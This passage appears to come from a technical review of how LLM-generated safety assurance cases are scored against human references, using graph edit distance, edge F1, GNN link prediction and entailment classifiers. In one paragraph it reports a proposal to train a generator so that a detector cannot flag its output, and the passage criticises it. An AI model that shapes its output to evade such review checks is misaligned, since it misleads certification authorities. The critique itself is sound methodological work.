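To find the exact edit distance between two trees, a program has to find the best way to pair the elements of one with those of the other. The two R18 trees have seven and eight elements, which gives 394,353 possible pairings if any element may be paired with any other or left out, and 1,768 if only elements of the same type may be paired. Two trees of 20 elements each have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ pairings when type is ignored. Good algorithms skip most of them, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large graphs. Limmer and Kriege show that it remains NP-hard even when both graphs are trees, at least for some choices of edit costs.

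For large cases, a developer can set a time limit on *graph_edit_distance*, a function in the Python graph library NetworkX. The function then returns the best value it has found when time runs out. This value may be higher than the true distance, and timeouts are more likely with large cases, so a model that writes long cases may look less repeatable than it is. No search is necessary when both cases contain the same known elements. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), a benchmark on data structures, compares the two sets of links directly in this situation. A developer could do the same for cases generated from an argument pattern with fixed identifiers.

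Software defaults can also change the result. Unless the user specifies otherwise, NetworkX ignores node attributes, including type, when it computes edit distance. If a run replaces the evidence element E3 with an unsupported sub-claim in the same position, the case loses a document and the flat metric changes by one for sub-claims and one for evidence, but the default edit distance is zero.

As *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) notes, users have to set the edit costs in advance. The R18 comparison shows how much depends on them:

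| What costs 1 | Distance between the two R18 trees |
|---|---|
| Every change to an element or link | 4 |
| Adding or deleting a link; elements are free | 3 |
| Every change to an element; links are free | 1 |
| Every edit in a tree edit distance | 3 |

If links don't count toward the distance, a program only has to match two lists of elements, which it can do quickly, and the result is close to the flat metric. Tree edit distance, a related measure, treats an element and the link above it as one unit. Adding C3 gives a distance of 1, and moving E3 gives a distance of 2, because the program deletes it and adds it again elsewhere. Limmer and Kriege point out that several versions of tree edit distance can be computed quickly, but they are not equivalent to graph edit distance.

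The common versions of tree edit distance also depend on the order of the branches. If a run lists the procedure before the contract and changes nothing else, the ordered distance with type labels is 2, although the argument is the same. Wang and colleagues' measure, STED, avoids this by finding the best match between branches in any order.

The distance also needs to be corrected for size, because a case with 60 elements can differ in far more ways than one with seven. One R18 tree has 13 elements and links in total and the other has 15, so deleting one and building the other would take 28 edits. The distance of 4 is 14% of that. Revalor and colleagues instead divide by the average number of nodes, which would give 4 / 7.5, or 0.53. *Structure-BiEval* (2026), a framework for scoring structured output, converts tree edit distance to a scale on which 1 means identical. A normalised figure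 is hard to interpret unless its author states which scale it is on.

Normalising can also make padded cases look more similar. If every run added the same ten generic evidence elements to the R18 case, the two trees would still be four edits apart, but the first percentage would fall from 14% to 6%.

### Adding the wording

A developer can make the distance sensitive to wording by changing the cost of pairing two elements. Revalor and colleagues use

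cost(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

where a and b are the embedding vectors of the two texts. For an assurance case, it would be sensible to forbid pairings between different types and to apply this cost within each type. "A working procedure exists" could then be paired with "The processor has a functioning process" at little cost, while pairing it with a claim about staff training would cost more. This would reveal the runs that have the same number of sub-claims but different ones.

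To save time, Revalor and colleagues match nodes and edges separately, without requiring a matched edge to join matched nodes. This is a poor choice for assurance cases. Moving E3 from C2 to C3, for example, changes which elements a link joins but not the number of links, so it might not increase the distance.

Text similarity is also unreliable for detecting the negated claim. "The contract contains the duty" and "The contract does not contain the duty" share most of their words, and an embedding model may place them close together. In Wang and colleagues' tests, STED gave an average similarity of 0.981 to files with harmless paraphrases and 0.954 to files whose meaning had changed, but the ranges overlap so much that no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly. The developer needs to check the paired claims for contradiction to catch a negated one, by reading them or by using a model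 trained for that purpose.

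## Comparing a generated case with a human-written one

Five consistent runs can all contain the same mistake, so researchers also compare generated cases with human-written reference cases. In the pattern experiments, Odu and colleagues compared the wording of the two cases as a whole. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared elements and links separately, which can show whether a model found the right claims but put the evidence under the wrong ones.

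### Matching elements and links

The method comes from dependency parsing, the task of working out which words in a sentence depend on which others. Researchers score a parser by comparing its links with those a person drew. Both versions contain the same words, so only the links can differ. Two assurance cases usually word their elements differently, so a program has to match corresponding elements before comparing the links.

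Let H be the set of elements in the human-written case and L the set in the generated one. The program calculates a similarity s(h, l), between 0 and 1, for every pair. It then looks for the one-to-one matching M with the largest total similarity:

M = the matching that maximises Σ s(h, l), summed over its pairs

Node recall is the share of human-written elements that have a partner:

node recall = |M| / |H|

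For the links, the program keeps only those that join two matched elements. Let E_H be the human-written links that remain, rewritten in terms of the generated partners, and let E_L be the generated links that remain. Then

edge precision = |E_H ∩ E_L| / |E_L|

edge recall = |E_H ∩ E_L| / |E_H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of generated links that also occur in the human-written case. Recall is the share of human-written links that also occur in the generated case. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

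The original R18 tree, with seven elements and six links, can serve as the reference case. Suppose that a model generates the same seven elements but swaps the contract clause E1 and the procedure document E2, and also makes the consultation record E3 support both sub-claims. The generated case has seven links, and four of them (C0–A1, A1–C1, A1–C2 and C2–E3) are in the reference case. The scores are:

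- precision = 4/7 ≈ 0.57
- recall = 4/6 ≈ 0.67
- F1 = 8/13 ≈ 0.62

Node recall is 1.00, so the scores correctly show that the fault is in the links, but not how serious it is. More than half the links are right, but in the generated case C1 isn't connected to the only document that supports it.

Ikhwantri and Marijan print |E_L| as the denominator of both precision and recall. This formula would make the two always equal, and recall in the example would be 0.57. But they report different values for precision and recall, so the formula is probably a misprint and their calculation is probably correct.

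Dropping the links of unmatched elements means that edge precision and recall don't penalize extra or missing elements. The second R18 tree, from the comparison of repeated runs, had an extra sub-claim C3 that held the consultation record. C3 has no match in the reference case, so its two links are dropped. The other five generated links all occur in the reference case, which gives an edge precision of 1.00 and an edge recall of 5/6. A model could add twenty irrelevant claims without lowering its edge precision. A model that left out E3 would have perfect edge recall, because the human-written link to E3 would be dropped too. Node recall would reveal that omission, but detecting the extra claims would require node precision, |M| / |L|, which Ikhwantri and Marijan don't report.

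### Edge scores on two sets of cases

Ikhwantri and Marijan collected 46 human-written cases and 217 generated ones from three earlier studies. Ankit Agrawal and colleagues published 39 of the human-written cases in 2019, each covering one safety requirement for a drone system. Those 39 have no generated counterparts, so the comparison uses only the other two studies.

| | Cases from Sivakumar and colleagues | Cases from Odu and colleagues |
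|---|---|---|
| Human-written cases | 2 | 5 |
| Generated cases | 32 | 185 |
| Average elements, human-written | 11.5 | 24.2 |
| Average elements, generated | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.042 | 0.105 |
| Node recall | 0.990 | 0.753 |
| Edge precision | 0.197 | 0.489 |
| Edge recall | 0.167 | 0.529 |
| Edge F1 | 0.176 | 0.503 |

They conclude that generated cases capture content more reliably than structure, but node recall gives little support for the claim about content. The formula has no minimum similarity, so the program keeps pairing elements until the shorter list runs out, even if the last pairs have little in common. Node recall then mostly compares the sizes of the cases. In the first source, the generated cases are usually longer, so nearly every human-written element is paired. In the second, the ratio of average sizes is 17.1 / 24.2, or 0.71, which is close to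 the reported recall of 0.753.

This is how node recall can be 0.99 when the average cosine is 0.04. The low cosine suggests that many of the matched nodes differ in meaning, although good paraphrases may also get low scores on this measure.

Poor pairs also lower the edge scores. If the program pairs a claim about radiation dose with one about the power supply, there is no reason to expect their links to agree, so an F1 of 0.18 may reflect poor pairing more than differences in structure. Pairing elements at random in cases of these sizes would give an F1 of about 0.07 for the first source and 0.05 for the second. The agreement in the first source is therefore two or three times what chance would produce, and in the second about ten times. Requiring a minimum similarity for each pair would make the scores easier to interpret. A developer could have people judge a sample of pairs, then choose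 the minimum that best separates real counterparts from accidental ones.

The published data lacked the generated links, so GPT-4o supplied them in a separate step, which the edge scores also measure. In the first source, GPT-4 had written the elements in 2023, so the edge score combines GPT-4's elements with GPT-4o's links.

The linking step could also have raised the scores. Ikhwantri and Marijan adapted the fullest prompt from the pattern experiments, including its predicates. If that prompt contained the pattern's own SupportedBy rules, GPT-4o could have copied many of the correct links, which might partly explain why the second source scored so much better. Anyone who still has the original outputs could recover the links without a model, because the indented lists that Odu and colleagues requested would show each element's parent.

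The 185 cases must also have come from many prompts, because GPT-4o wrote only about 20 cases with each. The F1 of 0.50 is therefore an average over prompts that gave the model everything and prompts that gave it very little.

Even the reference graphs are missing links. A connected case with n elements needs at least n − 1 links, so the five human-written cases in the second source, which have 121 elements between them, need at least 116. They have 112. A generated case that included one of the missing links would score lower on precision because the link isn't in the reference.

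### Predicting the links

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained models to predict which elements belong together. They mainly used graph neural networks, which start with a vector for the text of each element and then update it with the vectors of the elements linked to it. The network estimates the probability of a link from element i to element j as

p(i → j) = σ(hᵢᵀ W hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the updated vectors, W is a grid of numbers that the network learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

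They trained four networks on human-written cases, generated cases or both, then tested them on human-written cases. The table gives ROC-AUC and F1 scores for each. ROC-AUC is the probability that a network ranks a real link above a false one, and guessing gives 0.5. With equal numbers of real and false links, a program that always predicted a link would have an F1 of 0.67.

| Network | Trained on human-written cases | Trained on generated cases | Trained on both |
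|---|---|---|---|
| UniGraph | 0.855 / 0.717 | 0.667 / 0.448 | 0.868 / 0.769 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.796 / 0.816 | 0.636 / 0.525 | 0.768 / 0.802 |
| GAT | 0.704 / 0.634 | 0.513 / 0.201 | 0.609 / 0.455 |
| GCN | 0.687 / 0.611 | 0.490 / 0.037 | 0.599 / 0.411 |

Three small language models, given the text of each pair and six examples from human-written cases, had ROC-AUC scores between 0.51 and 0.59.

All four networks did much worse after training on generated cases alone. Ikhwantri and Marijan attribute this to a gap between human reasoning and that of language models. But most of the human-written cases come from the drone collection, so only the networks trained on human-written cases had examples from it in their training data. The change of subject and notation may account for much of the drop. A fairer control would be to train a network on human-written cases about other systems, but this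 dataset has only seven.

They also report that training on both kinds of case substantially improves performance, which is true compared with training on generated cases alone. But adding generated cases to human-written ones raised UniGraph's ROC-AUC by only 0.013, less than the standard deviation of 0.02 between its runs, and lowered the ROC-AUC of the other three networks. These figures suggest that a developer who already has human-written cases would gain little or nothing from adding generated ones.

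The high scores after training on human-written cases also call for some caution, because Ikhwantri and Marijan don't say whether they hid a link from the network before having it predict that link. If they didn't, the input contained part of the answer. When they removed UniGraph's graph layer, leaving only the text, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.677. They take this as evidence that structure helps, but the same kind of drop would occur if the graph had contained part of the answer.

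If the scores prove reliable, a reviewer could use such a network to find suspicious links. For the faulty R18 case, it might give a low probability to the link between the contract clause and the claim about a working procedure. But the network learns which links are common, not which evidence is strong enough. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that it may pick up structural patterns without ensuring that an argument is logically sound.

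### Telling generated cases from human-written ones

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained networks to classify whole cases as human-written or generated. Each network combines the vectors of all of a case's elements into one vector and calculates the label from that. The best networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, had an accuracy of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.98.

Always answering "generated" would be right for 85% of this test set and give an F1 of 0.92. The best networks' accuracy of 0.97 means that each made two mistakes in 72 cases. Given their F1, at least one of those mistakes was calling a human-written case generated, so they recognised nine or ten of the 11 human-written cases. That is clearly better than always giving the same answer, but 11 cases are too few for a precise error rate.

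The small language models had accuracies from 0.21 to 0.63, worse than always giving the same answer. Their F1 scores, all below 0.2, can't be compared directly with the networks' 0.98 because the two sets of scores seem to treat different classes as positive. On this test set, an accuracy of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.12 are possible together only if the positive class is "human-written", whereas the networks' F1 scores are possible only if it is "generated".

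It is also unclear what the networks detected. The other sources supply only seven human-written cases, some of which may be in the training set, so at least four of the 11 human-written test cases come from the drone collection. A network could recognise the drone cases by their subject or vocabulary without learning anything about how people argue. The networks relied more on elements than on links, which is consistent with this possibility.

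They acknowledge another possibility, that the networks detected traces of the prompt with which GPT-4o inferred the links. The 217 generated cases also cover only seven systems, so if runs for the same system were in both the training and test sets, the networks may have been recognising near-copies.

A stricter test would keep every case about one system out of training, then check whether the network could distinguish that system's human-written case from its generated ones. Ikhwantri and Marijan have published their dataset and the code for building the graphs and training the networks, so other researchers could run this test. They could also recalculate node recall with a minimum similarity.

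Ikhwantri and Marijan suggest using a classifier to flag generated cases for closer inspection. This would help a certification authority that doesn't know how a case was written, but a firm that generated its own case already knows. A flag also doesn't show whether the case is good. For future work, they propose training the generator against the classifier, so that it learns to write cases the classifier can't identify. This could make generated cases look more human without making them any sounder, and an authority could no longer rely on the flag.

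### Objections from two NASA researchers

All these scores assume that the reference case is worth matching. Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center question this assumption in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, seven of which proposed generating arguments or parts of them. Eight works tested effectiveness, and six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written.

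One of their objections is that the models may have been trained on the reference cases, which came from papers published before the models' training data ended. A model could then score well by recalling a case instead of constructing one. They object similarly to studies that quiz a model about the notation, because the answers are in online manuals. The quizzes they criticise apparently include the one Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.

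The reference cases are also small examples from academic papers. Real certification requires much that they leave out, and Graydon and Lehman point to aviation standards such as DO-178C, which covers software. A model that can reproduce these small cases may still lose track of dependencies in a large one. Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody has shown that this ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

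A published assurance case may still be unsound, and so a poor example to copy. Even experienced authors find these cases hard to write, as Bloomfield (2025) indicates in the title of a set of slides, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*. If a reference case has a circular argument or weak evidence, a model that corrects the fault loses points for doing so.

In the pattern experiments, the low scores without added knowledge suggest that memorisation does not explain most of the results. For the Baidu Apollo driving system, Odu and colleagues wrote a new reference case, which could hardly have been in GPT-4o's training data, but Apollo's developers did not review it, so its quality is uncertain.

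The researchers mostly accept the objections about size and realism. Odu and colleagues note that complete cases are hard to obtain, and Ikhwantri and Marijan explain that companies rarely publish them because the data is sensitive. A firm with its own archive could test a model on a large unpublished case that an authority has already accepted. This would answer the objections about memorisation and size and at least reduce the one about quality.

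Graydon and Lehman also make a broader argument, borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for the truth. They hold that language models reproduce patterns without knowing the principles behind them, and so expect models to struggle with unusual cases. They were judging models from early 2025 and before, and newer models may do much better. The objections to the reference cases don't depend on this judgement, because a stronger model is, if anything, more likely to have seen the published examples.

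They also want researchers to compare language models with realistic alternatives. If a model succeeds because it has learned common argument patterns, a firm could instead give those patterns to its engineers. It would be useful for researchers to give an engineer and a model the same pattern and documents, then have reviewers judge both cases without knowing which is which. The comparisons with reference cases measure how similar two finished documents are, so they don't show which way of producing them works better.

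The main benefit of writing a case may be what the writers learn about the system, rather than the finished document. Graydon and Lehman argue that the thinking is the hard part, and that automating the typing may save little. Bloomfield suggests that people may write good cases because they struggle, since the effort makes them understand the system. An engineer who tries to find evidence for C2, for example, may discover that the procedure doesn't work and fix it. If the firm generates the case instead, it could end up knowing less about its own procedure than if it had written the case by hand, even if the generated case matches the reference in every element.

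### Why a different case may be equally sound

Even a perfect reference case is only one way to argue for a claim. The original R18 case argues from the processor's promise and its ability to keep it. Another author might argue from the processor's record, as in this invented case:

- **Main claim**: the processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing.
  - **Argument**: the processor meets the duty if it has helped in time whenever a controller has asked.
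    - **Sub-claim**: the processor keeps a complete record of controllers' requests.
      - **Evidence**: the request log.
    - **Sub-claim**: it answered every request before the processing started.
      - **Evidence**: the answers it sent.
      - **Evidence**: the system logs that show when processing started.

This case has the same shape as the original, but only the main claim has the same meaning. Its score depends almost entirely on how the program treats the other elements:

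| Rule | Edge F1 against the original R18 case |
|---|---|
| No minimum similarity, and the program pairs elements in the same position | 1.00 |
| A minimum similarity that leaves only the main claims matched | Undefined, because no links remain |
| The same minimum similarity, but every link counts | 0.00 |

None of these scores helps a reviewer choose between the two cases. A new processor that has never received a request can't use the second case. For an established processor, the second case may be more convincing than the original, because it concerns what the processor did and not only what it promised. Article 28 also requires the contract to contain the duty, so the processor would still need the contract clause to show full compliance.

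The two cases can also agree while omitting the same problem. For example, a request sent to the unread mailbox would not appear in the request log, so the second case would miss that problem too.

A developer can allow for legitimate differences by asking two experts to write reference cases independently and scoring one against the other. If two lawyers' cases for R18 have an edge F1 of 0.5, a generated case that scores 0.5 against either of them agrees with it about as well as the other lawyer's case does. None of the comparisons described here includes a score between two experts, so it is hard to say whether an edge F1 of 0.50 is poor or close to the level of agreement two experts would reach.

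The list of differences is often more useful than the score. A claim that appears only in the generated case may be padding, or it may be something the human author overlooked, like the branch on safety standards that GPT-4 added to the case for an X-ray machine. If a claim appears only in the human-written case, the model may have missed it, or the argument may not need it. A reviewer can decide which by asking whether the main claim could still be false without the unmatched claim.

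## Testing whether the evidence supports the claims with inference models

A generated case can closely match a human-written one even if the evidence in both is weak. Inference models test more directly whether evidence supports a claim, by classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Ikhwantri and Marijan applied them to assurance cases in a 2025 study, and Ikhwantri and colleagues adapted the method in 2026 for the PATROLIoT wildfire monitor.

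### Turning the R18 tree into pairs

Each link in a CAE tree gives one pair of texts. Elements that are further apart can also form a pair. In the R18 tree, the consultation record E3 supports C2, which supports the main claim C0 through the argument A1, so E3 and C0 are three links, or hops, apart. The whole tree gives 14 pairs:

| Hops | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C0–A1, A1–C1, A1–C2, C1–E1, C2–E2, C2–E3 | 6 |
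| 2 | C0–C1, C0–C2, A1–E1, A1–E2, A1–E3 | 5 |
| 3 | C0–E1, C0–E2, C0–E3 | 3 |

The EXCLAIM trees seem to have another layer of arguments between the sub-claims and the evidence, which would explain why their longest paths have four hops.

For a multi-hop pair, the model can receive only the two ends or also the steps between them, which the researchers call the chain. With the evidence as the premise, the pair for E3 and C0 looks like this:

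- Without the chain: E3 → C0
- With the chain: E3 + C2 + A1 → C0

Training also requires pairs in which the premise doesn't support the hypothesis. Ikhwantri and colleagues make these by pairing an element with an unrelated claim at the same level of the tree. For R18, they could pair the contract clause E1 with C2, because a clause doesn't show that a working procedure exists.

The two studies run the inference in opposite directions. In 2025, Ikhwantri and Marijan used the parent as the premise and the child as the hypothesis, so the model tested whether C1 entails E1. The 2026 study used the child as the premise. The second direction matches how support works in an assurance case. Suppose E1 reads "Clause 9.4 requires the processor to help with prior consultation within five days." If that is true, the contract contains the duty, as C1 claims. But the contract could contain the duty without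 a five-day limit, so C1 does not entail E1. Similarly, a reviewer checking a reasoning step supposes that the sub-claims are true and asks whether the main claim follows, because starting from the main claim would assume what the case has to establish.

A model could still score well in either direction, because relevance works both ways. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C | E) / P(C) = P(E | C) / P(E)

By Bayes' theorem, if the evidence makes the claim more probable, the claim also makes the evidence more probable. Entailment can hold in only one direction. A developer can therefore take a sample of pairs where one text entails the other but not the reverse, and swap the texts. If the model's answers hardly change, it is probably detecting relevance rather than entailment.

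Both studies also make one pair per link, which ignores how sub-claims combine. In the R18 tree, C1 and C2 together are meant to establish C0. C1 and C0 as a pair are still labeled "entailment", although a promise in a contract doesn't show that the processor helps. A better premise would contain both sub-claims. A program could build such joint premises from the PATROLIoT trees, which label each argument AND or OR.

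### Compliance detection on real agreements

The first EXCLAIM experiment used real contracts instead of trees. Each premise was a GDPR requirement, and each hypothesis was a sentence from a data processing agreement. The labels came from *A Multi-solution Study on GDPR AI-enabled Completeness Checking of DPAs* (Azeem and Abualhaija, 2023), for which three graduate law students read 31,185 sentences and marked 3,387 as satisfying at least one of 19 provisions. On a shared sample, the students' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

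Ikhwantri and Marijan trained several small language models on these data, including some already trained on legal texts. They either fine-tuned all of a model's weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-RoBERTa | LoRA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
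| Legal-BERT | Full fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| BERT | Full fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | LoRA | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | Full fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompt with worked examples | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The best score depended heavily on the training method, since Legal-RoBERTa learned nothing useful with full fine-tuning. The scores are probably averages over the two labels, because several published F1 values are lower than their precision and recall would give. With such averages, a model that gives every pair the same answer can score 0.50 on all three measures only if nearly every pair has that label. The failed runs therefore suggest that almost all the test pairs are "not entailment". If so, the F1 of 0.88 could be the average of a near-perfect score on those pairs and about 0.77 on the "entailment" pairs.

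Ikhwantri and Marijan consider their results comparable to those of Azeem and Abualhaija, who had trained classifiers to match sentences to provisions. The best F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision, was 0.87 for EXCLAIM and 0.90 for the earlier classifiers. However, Azeem and Abualhaija scored whether a whole agreement satisfied each provision, across 30 agreements, while the EXCLAIM scores are for individual pairs, so the two methods of scoring could give considerably different results on the same data.

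Azeem and Abualhaija also had very few examples of R18, with 30 sentences for training and two for evaluation. In their first comparison, none of the four fine-tuned language models had an F2 above 0.56 on that provision.

They preferred F2 because an analyst can discard a false match more easily than find a missed one. That is reasonable for someone searching a contract, but in an assurance case a false "entailment" may be the worse error, because it makes an unsupported claim look supported, so nobody has a reason to check it.

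### What "entailment" means in these data

In the EXCLAIM data, "entailment" means that the sentence and the requirement belong to the same requirement class, because the students' original task was to decide which provisions a sentence satisfied. The general promise to fulfil any applicable data-protection law can therefore be labelled "entailment" for R18 without mentioning prior consultation. Neither text strictly entails the other. To get from the promise to R18, a reader must assume that fulfilling the law includes helping the controller with one of the controller's own legal duties.

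A yes-or-no label also can't record partial compliance. The list of 45 GDPR requirements first appeared in a preprint by Amaral, Azeem and colleagues (2022), *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR*. They discuss a clause on reporting data breaches that partially satisfies two requirements, in their view, but doesn't specify whom the controller must notify. Their tool scores a sentence by the share of a requirement's key elements it contains. For R18, the elements might be the processor, help, the controller, consultation of the authority, and the time before processing starts. The clause about applicable law would contain perhaps two of the five. The tool's accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when a person reviewed the matches that scored 0.5 or less, about 12 sentences per agreement.

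Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how much a stricter definition of entailment changes the labels in ContractNLI. This public dataset contains 607 non-disclosure agreements, each compared with the same 17 statements. Under the stricter definition, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. This moved 71 examples from "entailment" to "neutral", about a third of the original "entailment" labels, judging by the published totals. For example, one contract allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

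Annotators still had to use judgement under the stricter rule. They agreed on 81% of the examples and mostly disagreed about whether a premise entailed the hypothesis or left it undecided. Anyone who trains a model for assurance cases has to choose between the legal and the strict definition, and readers need to know which one the labels follow.

### Accuracy by number of hops

Ikhwantri and Marijan used assurance cases generated by language models for the multi-hop experiment. They trained inference models on cases for 15 requirements (103,838 pairs) and tested them on cases for the other requirements (12,875 pairs). Without the intermediate steps, the F1 score fell as the number of hops increased. Models that received those steps did better, and the researchers conclude that inference models struggle with deep reasoning unless they are given the steps.

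The labels may be part of the reason, because a single document usually establishes less about a distant claim than about the one directly above it. The consultation record E3 is fair evidence for C2, but a careful reader would not conclude from one record that the processor generally meets its duty (C0). The tree still labels the pair E3 and C0 "entailment", so a model that answers "not entailment" is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. This should happen more often on longer paths.

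The test set may also be unbalanced. The pairs with one to four hops total 9,654. If the remaining 3,221 pairs are the unsupported ones, a program that always answered "entailment" would be right 75% of the time.

Testing the whole chain at once can miss weak evidence. In the pair E3 + C2 + A1 → C0, the premise already includes C2, the claim that a working procedure exists. A model could reach C0 from C2 and A1 while ignoring E3, so it might give the same answer even if E3 were irrelevant. To test the evidence, a developer has to examine the single step from E3 to C2, and can then check separately whether C1 and C2 together support C0.

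Small doubts also accumulate along a path. If each of three steps independently held with probability 0.9, all three would hold with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A single "entailment" label for the whole path would not show which step caused most of the doubt.

### Testing the explanations

A compliance officer who sees "not entailment" will want to know why. Ikhwantri and Marijan tried four methods that score each word by its influence on the model's output. Two calculate how sensitive the output is to each word, and the other two, LIME and SHAP, remove words and measure how the output changes.

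They then tested whether these explanations were faithful, meaning that the highlighted words were the ones the model had used. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

For example, suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for E1 and C1. If removing "assist", "prior" and "consultation" lowers it to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.65. If those three words alone give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. Sufficiency here measures how closely the chosen words alone reproduce the model's original probability, not whether the evidence is strong enough for its claim.

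LIME gave the highest comprehensiveness, averaging 0.67 for Legal-RoBERTa. The average was 0.79 when the model's prediction was correct and 0.28 when it was wrong. Low comprehensiveness might therefore help identify doubtful predictions, though Ikhwantri and Marijan did not test this.

The best sufficiency score, an average of 0.006 for Legal-BERT with SHAP, is near zero only because it combines 0.367 for correct predictions with −0.061 for incorrect ones. These averages are consistent only if about 16% of the predictions were correct, which is hard to reconcile with Legal-BERT's F1 of 0.86. The explanation test may have used a different set of pairs, or "correct" may have a narrower meaning there.

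In the multi-hop experiment, adding the chain raised comprehensiveness for some combinations of model and method. It improved sufficiency only for RoBERTa, and only with two of the methods.

A faithful explanation can show that a model's answer rests on a bad reason. If a model outputs "entailment" because the word "consultation" occurs in both texts, an explanation that highlights that word is faithful, and it would give the officer good grounds to distrust the answer.

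### The PATROLIoT evaluator

Ikhwantri and colleagues had the more practical aim of checking cases for a product with few human-labelled examples. They converted 40 of their generated PATROLIoT cases, which covered four requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, into about 2,700 training pairs without the chain and 4,200 with it. The test pairs came from an independent auditor's records on three other requirements, including the auditor's comments, the company's responses and the gaps in its evidence.

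They fine-tuned BERT on these pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on audit records and on pairs that a language model wrote without seeing the company's documents. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training data | Chain | Accuracy | F1 | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records | Yes | 0.53 | 0.23 | 16 of 30 |
| Audit records | No | 0.54 | 0.23 | 13 of 24 |
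| Generated without the documents | Yes | 0.70 | 0.69 | 21 of 30 |
| Generated with the documents | Yes | 0.83 | 0.82 | 25 of 30 |
| Generated with the documents | No | 0.88 | 0.85 | 21 of 24 |

The result is promising for a small firm, since a model trained only on generated cases did much better on real audit records than one trained on the few records available. But the test is so small that the 95% confidence interval for 21 correct answers out of 24 runs from about 69% to 96%.

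The fair way to judge the benefit of the documents is to compare 0.83 with 0.70, because both figures include the chain. The difference is four pairs out of 30. Some of it may come from vocabulary, since the cases written from the company's documents describe the same product as the audit records. A test on another firm's product would show whether the model had learned more than PATROLIoT's technical terms.

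It is also unclear what the accuracy measures, because Ikhwantri and colleagues don't explain how they decided which pairs from the audit records counted as "entailment". A pair might be consistent because the company's response addressed the auditor's comment, without showing that the evidence was adequate.

When a firm applies the evaluator to a generated case, the text of each pair comes from description and rationale fields that the generator wrote along with the claims. If the generator described an unapproved draft as "the approved consultation procedure", the evaluator could not detect the error. A safer premise for E2 would be a passage quoted from the document, with the document's status and date.

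### An expert's view of the explanations

The product owner of PATROLIoT then reviewed 60 predictions with the influential words highlighted. Half came from BERT and half from Llama 3.2 1B, which had learned the task from examples in its prompt. The product owner gave each explanation four ratings from 1 to 5, for whether the highlighted words justified the answer, were necessary, were enough, and increased trust. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated the same explanations.

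| | BERT, chain | BERT, no chain | Llama, chain | Llama, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's mean rating | 2.89 | 3.06 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| Model judge's mean rating | 3.19 | 3.38 | 3.17 | 3.27 |
| Expert agreed with the prediction | 50.0% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Model judge agreed with the prediction | 11.1% | 25.0% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

The expert's highest mean rating, 3.06, is about the middle of the scale. The same explanations scored only 2.50 for trust.

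The agreement figures are more worrying. BERT without the chain matched 88% of the audit labels, but the expert thought only 41.7% of its predictions were technically correct. That figure fits 5 of 12 predictions, and the figure with the chain fits 9 of 18, so both are imprecise. The expert could also answer "unsure", which would lower agreement without implying an error. Even so, the gap suggests that the audit labels and the expert's judgments may reflect different standards.

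The expert was a co-author of the study and worked for the company that makes the product. Ikhwantri and colleagues acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias and used the model judge as an independent check. But the judge's verdicts on which predictions were correct differed from the expert's, and it rated both models' explanations about equally. Its results therefore don't confirm that the expert's ratings were unbiased. A second engineer from outside the project would have been a better check.

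### Why the chain helped in only one study

The intermediate steps improved the results in the EXCLAIM experiment, but for PATROLIoT the accuracy was 0.83 with them (five errors in 30 pairs) and 0.88 without them (three errors in 24 pairs). The PATROLIoT difference may be due to chance, and the comparison is not matched because the two sets differ in size.

If the difference is real, the most likely cause is the test data. Ikhwantri and Marijan trained and tested on trees generated by the same language models, so the chains looked alike in training and testing. The PATROLIoT model was trained on trees but tested on chains that the researchers had assembled from audit tables. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the model may have become too specialised in hierarchical trees, or that errors may have accumulated over the steps.

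The unsupported pairs could also have exaggerated the chain's usefulness in EXCLAIM. An unsupported pair has no real path connecting its two ends, so the researchers had to leave out the chain or take one from elsewhere. Neither study reports which they did. If the chain was missing or obviously mismatched, a model could have recognised these pairs without judging support. That shortcut would work well on test cases built the same way, but less well on audit records.

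One way to test whether a model relies on the evidence would be to give every unsupported pair a plausible chain. For R18, this could mean keeping the chain for E3 and C0 but replacing the consultation record with a record of a different kind of meeting. A model that relied on the evidence would change its answer.

### Relevance and sufficiency

An unrelated claim makes an easy negative example, because the model can often reject the pair on subject or vocabulary alone, without judging how strong the evidence is. The following invented pairs are harder. In each, the claim is that the processor has a working procedure for helping with prior consultation, and the correct answer is "not entailment".

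| Evidence | What the model has to notice |
|---|---|
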